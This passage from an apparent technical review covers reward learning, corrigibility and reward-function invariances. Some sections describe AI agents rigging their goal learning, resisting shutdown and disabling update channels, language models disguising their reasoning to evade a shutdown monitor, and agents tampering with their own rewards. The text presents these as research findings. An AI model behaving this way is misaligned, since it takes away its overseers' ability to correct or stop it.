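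An agent that learns its goal may also be able to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

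They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the answers only reveal a fact about the world that the agent can't change. This holds if the parents always agree, since asking either one reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has a 50% chance of either career whichever parent it asks, but when the tosses differ, the choice of parent decides the career.

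Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent starts one step from the father and two from the mother. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Until the agent has asked a parent, it gives each career a weight of one half. The mother's answer counts as correct.

| What the parents will say | Learning process | What the agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the correct function | Best available |
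|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

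In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say but makes a pointless trip to hear it. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows it won't like the answer. An agent can also choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both the banker and doctor reward functions, the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. A compensatory reward of 9 for hearing "doctor" would remove this motive, since asking the father would then be worth $1 + 9 = 10$.

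An unriggable process can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

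The remedy is to base the agent's goal on what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now can forge the message. If the instruction instead refers to the goal the person *would* have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about its goal from a forged message. But such an agent may also ignore a correction that people make only because of what it has done. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

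Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent both learn by an uninfluenceable process and ignore future changes to that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with a fixed reward function, and the agent will not have tried to prevent this.

### Gaps in preference and free refusals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the problem is hard to avoid for a wide class of agents. His theorem, as set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), covers agents that can make a press of their shutdown button more or less likely and that satisfy six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and caring about interference with the button only for its consequences. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen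 after one.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but any small advantage on one side would give the agent a preference. Thornley instead proposes giving an agent *incomplete* preferences, so that it doesn't rank histories of different lengths. A small improvement to one history then doesn't make it preferable to a longer or shorter one. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that people's power to override an agent hinders almost any goal the agent regards as settled, but accepts that the argument doesn't cover Thornley's agents, because no single number can represent their preferences.

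Hudson objects that Thornley's method can reduce performance, and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Thorstad also thinks the proposed solutions reduce performance too much, and he questions whether the theorem supports fears of catastrophe. A preference for carrying on can depend on whether anyone has asked the agent to stop, as with Thorstad's dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked.

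Hudson's own method keeps complete preferences. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways. The warehouse robot, for example, would have no reason to spend a step disabling the update channel before it takes the large parcel. The agent's new reward for an action is the return it predicts it would get under the original goal *if it refused updates*, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them. The discount factor is 0, so the agent considers only this immediate reward.

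| Action | New reward if it refuses updates | New reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large parcel directly | 8 | $8 + \delta$ |
| Disable the channel first | 6.4 | $6.4 + \delta$ |

The robot takes the parcel directly and accepts any update that arrives. As with compensation, it loses nothing by accepting, because its reward doesn't depend on what the update does to its later behaviour. Hudson proved that this works, without reducing performance before an update, for every goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can block updates in some other way without losing anything, so the designers have to make sure it loses at least a little by disrupting the channel. In Hudson's tests, a prompt based on the method greatly reduced how often language models disguised their written reasoning to escape a monitor that could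 shut them down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on such methods. Soares and colleagues want an agent to shut down when its button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. No single reward function can guarantee all of this across a class of environments where the agent can switch itself off or replace its rewards with a large constant. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards with a discount factor above 0, so it doesn't apply to Hudson's agent.

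Trained models provide some evidence about resistance to shutdown, but it is hard to interpret. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving this instruction priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

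In a follow-up, the resistance disappeared once researchers at Google DeepMind explained in the prompt how the models should let the shutdown happen. This suggests much of it came from conflicting instructions to finish the task, rather than a stable preference for staying on. One fixed scenario can't separate these explanations well, and it may leak into the training data of later models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses the second problem by inserting shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks, including real work with software developers.

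## Which reward edits matter while a model is being trained?

The agents discussed so far plan with their reward function, but developers of language models mostly use reward functions for training. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a program or a person scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more likely. Once training is over, the model runs without the reward function, so an edit to the function matters only if it changes how the algorithm adjusts the model.

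Some algorithms use only the order of the scores, while others use the exact gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an edit doesn't change some intermediate quantity, such as a ranking, it can't change anything that depends on the rewards only through that quantity. We can therefore find a method's harmless edits by looking for the step at which it discards information.

### Picking the best of several answers

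Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a *reward model* (usually a neural network that predicts people's judgements) scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. If three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, changing the scores to 1, 2 and 1,000 makes no difference. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the method uses only the ranking of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation has no effect on the choice. Each prompt can have its own transformation, because answers to different prompts are never compared.

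This class is much larger than the positive affine transformations. An agent that chooses between gambles averages over outcomes, which is why changing a payoff from 11 to 9 could reverse its choice even though the outcomes stayed in the same order. Best-of-n sampling scores the answers after the model has written them and never averages the scores.

The harm from an edit that reorders answers depends on where in the ranking it reorders them. When the highest-ranked of n answers is selected, the chance that it comes from the top 1% of what the model might write is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 4% for 4 answers and 47% for 64. An edit that scrambled only the top 1% would barely affect the reward model's average accuracy, but with 64 answers it could spoil nearly half of the selections. In Gui and colleagues' tests on real answers, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in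 code generation.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty for change

When developers train a model on a reward, they often penalise it for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a copy from before this stage of training. For each prompt $x$, the trained model $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $y$ is an answer and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. (In the softmax formula given earlier, $\beta$ had the opposite role.) The best policy is

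$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

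Adding $f(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies each exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. The factor cancels, even if the shift differs between prompts. This is potential shaping for a single-step task. The model doesn't choose its prompt, just as the warehouse robot doesn't choose its starting state.

Doubling the reward changes the trained policy, because it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, one answer scores a point more than the other, and $\beta = 1$. The trained policy then gives the better answer with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Doubling the reward raises this to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ as well would bring the probability back to 73%.

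No other edits are harmless if $\beta$ stays fixed because, as with a softmax policy, the probabilities reveal the exact gaps. If training multiplies the probability of $y_1$ by $m_1$ and that of $y_2$ by $m_2$, then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_2}.$$

The exception is an answer that the reference model never gives. Its reward can be anything, since the penalty for giving it would be infinite.

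In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this class. They call two reward functions equivalent if $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$, and they proved that equivalent functions lead to the same best policy. They also proved that equivalent functions predict the same choices under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of people's choices, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. No number of comparisons can therefore tell equivalent functions apart, but the choice between them doesn't affect the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each class contains a function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lets developers fit the policy to people's choices without training a reward model first.

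A strictly increasing transformation that isn't a shift can change the result of training a lot. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares an answer that people would prefer to a standard reference answer 99% of the time with one they would prefer 99.9% of the time. The two Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 2.3, so with $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10, although most people would hardly notice the difference between the answers. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer, the factor is $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. Best-of-n sampling would pick the same answer with either reward.

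This transformation also makes a harmless edit harmful. Lowering all the original rewards for the prompt by 5 would not have changed the comparisons or the original best policy, but applying the same formula to the lower rewards would give a factor of about 2.2 instead of 1.01. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the reference answer's reward first, which removes any shift. In their experiments, the transformed rewards made models more helpful and less harmful than the raw rewards did, and reduced reward hacking.

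Developers can also rescale the rewards for each prompt on purpose. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied training for the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. They proved that it has the same best policy as ordinary training in which the reward for a correct answer is

$$k\,(1 - p^*)^{k-1},$$

where $p^*$ is the trained model's chance of success on that prompt. With $k = 4$, a correct answer earns 2.9 on a prompt that the trained model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 on one that it solves 90% of the time. In both cases a correct answer still beats a wrong one, so a best-of-n sampler would ignore the change.

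### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The algorithm then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 10, 10, 30 and 30 have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so they give the same advantages and the same update.

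Shifting or rescaling the rewards never changes the advantages in GRPO, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* *SetGRPO* (2026) tested this with four positive affine transformations on saved groups of answers and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. Each prompt can have its own shift and scale, so GRPO would also cancel the multipliers that Matrenok and colleagues use. Doubling the rewards does not weaken the KL penalty in GRPO either, because GRPO adds the penalty after standardising the rewards.

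Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so any strictly increasing transformation of the reward is harmless, as it is for best-of-n sampling. In larger groups, the advantages also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so only positive affine transformations are harmless.

Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed one, Dr. GRPO, because the division changes how much weight each prompt gets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculated this effect for answers that are either right or wrong. The update on a prompt points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its length is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ in GRPO and to $\sigma^2$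 without the division. If one of eight answers is right, $\sigma$ is 0.33, and if four are right, it is 0.5. The harder prompt therefore gets 66% of the easier one's weight in GRPO, but 44% without the division.

Without the division, shifting all the rewards for a prompt is still harmless, but rescaling them changes how strongly that prompt influences the model. Rescaling the rewards for all prompts by the same factor is equivalent to changing the step size, unless another term, such as a KL penalty, stays fixed. The same edits are harmless in RLOO, an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), RLOO's advantages differ from Dr. GRPO's only by a constant factor.

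The table shows three edits applied to one group of three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The KL penalty column assumes that the reference model gives each answer equal probability and that $\beta = 1$.

| New rewards | Best-of-n picks | Share of the third answer with a KL penalty | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (no edit) | Third | 67% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1, 0, 1 |
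| 5, 6, 7 | Third | 67% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 2, 4 | Third | 87% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 0, 1, 10 | Third | Over 99.9% | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 | −3.67, −2.67, 6.33 |

GRPO's indifference to scale applies only to the total reward. As with the penalty for scratching the warehouse floor, rescaling one part of the reward can change which answer scores higher. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO is invariant to such edits and proposes a version that is unaffected when developers rescale each part separately.

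Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny bonus very influential. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and differ only in bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for apparent progress. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the bonuses had been 1, 2, 3 and 4. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents whose training collapsed in this way. Their bonus was the change in a potential that scored the agent's own predictions, and in groups where every attempt failed, shrinking the bonus didn't weaken its effect. The theorem on potential shaping didn't apply, because the potential depended on the agent's policy. If the potential had been fixed and zero at the end of every attempt, with no discounting, all attempts from the same start would have had the same total bonus, and subtracting the mean would have removed it.

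### When one answer has tampered with its reward

An edit to the reward function applies to every attempt in a group, whereas an agent that tampers during one attempt may change only that attempt's reward. Suppose two of four attempts fail and earn 0, one succeeds honestly and earns 1, and in the last the agent sets its own reward to 100. The mean reward is 25.25 and the standard deviation is 43.2.

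| Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 (nobody tampers) | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | −0.90, −0.90, 0.30, 1.51 |
| 0, 0, 1, 100 | −0.59, −0.59, −0.56, 1.73 |
| 100, 100, 100, 1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row, the update reinforces tampering and discourages the honest success almost as much as a failure. It discourages the honest success whenever the tampered reward is above 3, because the group's mean reward is then above 1. Once most attempts tamper, as in the fourth row, the update strongly discourages an attempt that returns to honest work.

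If every attempt in the group gets a reward of 100, the model learns nothing from them, so the rewards make the tampering neither more nor less common.

Dividing by the standard deviation limits the size of the update but doesn't change its direction. In a group of $G$ answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four, so setting the reward to a million would give the tampering attempt almost the same advantage as setting it to 100. Without the division, the tampering attempt's advantage would be 74.75, about 100 times what the honest success gets when no attempt tampers.

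GRPO reinforces tampering only if the tampering raises an attempt's reward relative to the rest of its group. If one attempt added 100 to the reward of all four attempts in its group, the mean would also rise by 100, so GRPO would not reinforce the edit, though a hedonistic agent would have been glad to make it.

### What the best policy leaves out

The result for the KL penalty describes the optimal policy. Real training takes a limited number of steps from a particular starting point, so an edit that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still affect how close the model gets to it.

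In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow if a reward model gives similar rewards to all the answers that a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[3]{v}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the rewards. All else being equal, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the lower bound on this time ten times as long.

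Razin and colleagues moved the ground-truth rewards closer together without changing the order of any answers, then used them to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using RLOO. The model improved much more slowly than models trained with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of its answers correctly. The researchers had first put all the rewards on the same scale, so their overall size does not explain the difference. The same change would have been harmless for best-of-n sampling, because it kept the answers in the same order.

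Developers sometimes make a similar change when they choose a rating scale. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a scale from 0 to 10 with a coarser one that allowed only −2, −1, 1 and 2. With the coarser scale, the average score over 16 answers on familiar tasks rose from 0.37 to 0.56, while the chance that at least one of the 16 was right fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

Training algorithms also limit each step in ways that don't depend on the reward. GRPO uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to raise the probability of a piece of text once that probability has grown by more than a set fraction. With a 20% limit, the incentive stops at 1.2% for a continuation that started at 1%, and at 72% for one that started at 60%. A single round of updates therefore tends to add more probability to continuations that were already likely, however high the reward.

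Some researchers think clipping explains why training on random rewards can improve a model's scores. This is surprising because if a coin toss decides each reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so there is nothing to learn. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a set of maths problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

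One explanation is that clipping amplified a style of reasoning that resembles code, which the model already tended to use. Another is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, which depend on how strong the model is to begin with. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes these conflicting findings as a sign that this kind of training is poorly understood. The findings do show that a higher score after training is poor evidence of a good reward function.

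### Why shaping changes what an agent tries

An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover good actions before it can prefer them. Potential shaping keeps the best policy the same, but it can change which actions the agent tries first. Wiewiora showed exactly how for Q-learning. Suppose one learner gets the shaping bonus, and another gets no bonus but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every estimated Q-value for state $s$. After each step, the first learner changes its estimate in proportion to

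$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Rearranging the terms gives

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big],$$

which is the second learner's correction. If both have the same experiences, their estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so if they choose actions by comparing Q-values, they also behave the same way.

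For example, suppose the warehouse robot, with potentials of 1 at the dock and 5 upstairs, moves each estimate halfway to its new target. With shaping and initial estimates of 0, the robot earns a bonus of 3 on its first ride in the lift, which raises the estimate for that action to 1.5. Without shaping, but with the potentials as initial estimates, the estimate starts at 1 and the target is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so the estimate rises to 2.5, which is still 1 higher than with shaping.

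Wiewiora warns that a bad potential can slow learning as much as bad initial value estimates can. If the estimates start too low, the time an agent takes to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. In a deterministic task, that time grows only polynomially if the estimates start high enough, because untried actions look better than ones that turned out worse than estimated.

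Adding a constant to every reward works in a similar way. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that a negative shift makes agents explore more, because the actions they have tried look worse than those they haven't, and that a positive shift makes them favor actions they have already tried.

Even with a perfect potential, how well an agent learns depends on its initial value estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave agents on a 25-by-25 grid a potential equal to each state's exact value. Agents with initial estimates of 0 or 0.01 learned the task, but those starting at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Because initial estimates are hard to adjust directly in a neural network, Müller and Kudenko recommend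 making up for unsuitable ones by shifting the potential of every state except the final ones.

### Does the model come to want the reward?

In all these algorithms, the reward affects the model through the size and direction of an update. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* starts from this point and argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not involve thinking about reward. For example, a model rewarded for correct proofs might learn to check each step without representing the number that the training program assigns.

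The argument also applies to tampering. A theorem about optimal policies covers every action the agent could take, including those it never tries, but an update can reinforce tampering only after the agent has tampered. Proofs that learning algorithms find the best policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner objects that these proofs don't apply to a real agent, because it won't explore wireheading in that way.

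The protection this gives depends on the amount of training. Suppose a model tampers in one answer out of a million, each occurrence makes tampering 20% more likely, and nothing else affects it. The first occurrence takes about a million answers on average, the second takes about 830,000 more, and the intervals keep shrinking, so tampering is common by about 6 million answers. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each, so a single pass would produce about 9 million answers.

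One reply to Turner is that a capable agent that plans with a model of the world can work out that tampering would increase its reward before it ever tries it. People, for example, keep inventing new ways to stimulate their own reward systems, even though societies work to discourage them. Turner accepts that training could produce an agent that strongly values reward, but he doesn't think this is the default outcome.

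Another reply, similar to Cohen and colleagues' point about the number in the robot's memory, is that rewards can't train a model out of aiming at the reward signal, because a model with that aim does at least as well in training as an equally capable one that aims at the intended task. Turner answers that training strengthens the computations that produced rewarded actions, rather than selecting for accurate beliefs about where reward comes from, and that the order of events may matter. If a model came to care about diamonds before it learned anything about its training, later updates might be too weak to replace that aim, and the model might prevent them.

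Critics doubt that the order matters that much. They suggest that a large network may contain the beginnings of many possible aims from the start, and that each piece of training data has roughly the same effect whenever it arrives. They hold this view tentatively, and find it more plausible for language models than for agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. They also point out that penalising every observed attempt to tamper would not prevent other failures, such as manipulating the people who give the rewards.

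The dispute affects which invariance results a developer can rely on. Two reward functions that produce the same update from every group of answers, as those related by a positive affine transformation do under GRPO, produce the same trained model, whatever its aims turn out to be. Reward functions that share only their best policies may reinforce different behaviour during training, so the resulting models could have different aims.

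## How can an edited reward function be compared with the original?

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) propose comparing reward functions directly, which would let developers judge how much an edit matters before they train a model on the new function. Developers could instead train one policy on each function and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. A good result can also mislead. The paper describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward function ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst of the three.

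### Why subtraction misleads

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to take the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The warehouse robot's original rewards are 3 for the small parcel, 0 for the lift and 10 for the handover. Shaping with the bad guess of −20 for the upstairs potential changes them to 3, −16 and 30. The distance is $\sqrt{0^2 + 16^2 + 20^2} = 25.6$, even though the edit is pure shaping and changes none of the robot's decisions.

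Now suppose the designers use units 100 times as large, so the rewards are 0.03, 0 and 0.1. A sign error turns them into −0.03, 0 and −0.1. The robot now takes the small parcel, because a return of −0.03 is better than −0.08. The edit reverses the ranking of the parcels, but the distance is only 0.21. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this measure can put two functions with the same ranking of policies arbitrarily far apart, and two with opposite rankings arbitrarily close together.

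Some reversals are minor. If the small parcel had been worth 7.9 and an edit raised this to 8.1, the robot would switch parcels but lose only 0.1 under the original function. A useful distance should therefore be small when acting on the edited function loses little reward under the original.

### Removing the shaping and the scale

The distances that researchers have proposed since 2020 follow a common recipe:

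1. Map each function to a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping.
2. Divide by the overall size of the result, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Gleave and colleagues' version is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its canonical form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

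where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution and $A$ is a random action. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so it lowers their average by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The average for leaving $s'$ cancels the potential on arrival in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

The other two steps use the correlation $\rho$ between the canonical rewards, which ignores scale. The *Pearson distance* is

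$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for unrelated functions and 1 for opposite ones.

For example, suppose a heater is either cold or warm, the reward depends only on its current and next state, and $\gamma = 0.5$. An edit doubles every reward and then adds shaping with a potential of 10 for the warm state.

| Step | Original | Edited | Original, canonical | Edited, canonical |
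|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay cold | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Warm up | 4 | 13 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cool down | 0 | −10 | −4.5 | −9 |
| Stay warm | 8 | 11 | 4.5 | 9 |

With both states equally likely, the original rewards average 2 from the cold state, 4 from the warm state and 3 overall. The canonical reward for staying warm is therefore $8 + 0.5 \times 4 - 4 - 0.5 \times 3 = 4.5$. Every edited canonical reward is exactly twice the original one, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Without the canonical form, the correlation would be 0.80 and the distance 0.32. An edit that swaps the original rewards for cooling down and staying warm has an EPIC distance of 0.85, and the best policy under it is to switch the heater on and off.

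Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $J_A$ is the expected return under $R_A$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. $K$ measures how well the sample covers the steps the two policies take, since neither policy may take any step more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the sample. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, but it can be very loose. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, uniform sampling guarantees only that $K$ is at most 40,000.

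In practice, the distance predicted returns better than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues used four methods to learn a reward function for a maze in which a point has to get around a wall. Two of the learned functions had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, and policies trained on them had average true returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true rewards. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of −27 and −31. The distances also predicted which functions would work after the researchers moved the wall.

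EPIC can also detect a difference that does not yet affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. Both have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but on a slippery grid one of them makes a detour worthwhile.

### Using what is known about the environment

EPIC draws its states independently, so it needs the reward for jumping from any state to any other. A learned reward function may give a meaningless number for a home robot that teleports across a room, because its training data contained nothing similar. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random jumps with steps from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses

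$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ now follows from $s$ and $S''$ from $s'$. The last term can still pair states that no single step connects, but they are at least close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested two reward distances, EPIC and DARD, on a reward function that was correct, apart from shaping, for every possible step and random for impossible ones. In a game of avoiding bouncing balls, its distance from the true function was 0.64 with EPIC and 0 with DARD. They also compared two learned reward functions for a simulated robot arm. With EPIC, the function learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true one (0.165) than the function learned from reward labels (0.182), but the policy trained on it got a return of only 33, against 82 for the other. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of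 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for reward labels. DARD works poorly where all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned function then mostly determines the distance.

DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same. If the environment may change, EPIC can have an advantage because it also includes impossible steps in its comparison, and some of those may become possible.

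### What a distance can guarantee

Neither canonical form removes successor redistribution, which is harmless when the transition probabilities are fixed. Skalse and colleagues therefore defined a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, whose canonical forms remove it too. One of them takes any fixed policy $\pi$ and calculates

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V_\pi(s) + \gamma V_\pi(S')\big].$$

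For the printing press, let $\pi$ be the policy of running it every day. The canonical reward for an action is the gain or loss from taking it once and running the press afterwards. Resting the press gives $1 - 7.5 + 0.8 \times 7.5 = -0.5$. The table uses the square-root measure for both size and distance, so distances run from 0 to 2.

| Edit to the press | Run | Rest | Sell | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
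| None | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Pay 1.5 for surviving a run and 7.5 for breaking | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Shaping with a potential of 10 while in use | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Double every reward | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Raise the reward for resting to 1.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Raise the reward for resting to 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.39 |

The insurance payments in the second row have a positive EPIC distance. Running the press is still best in the fifth row but not in the sixth, and the distance grows steadily between them, so it is not a test of whether the best policy has changed.

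Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two functions rank all policies alike. They also proved bounds in both directions. If $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

by the standard of $R_1$, where $U$ is a constant for the environment. Conversely, some such switch always loses at least a fixed multiple of the same product. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for improvement if this worst-case loss is what matters.

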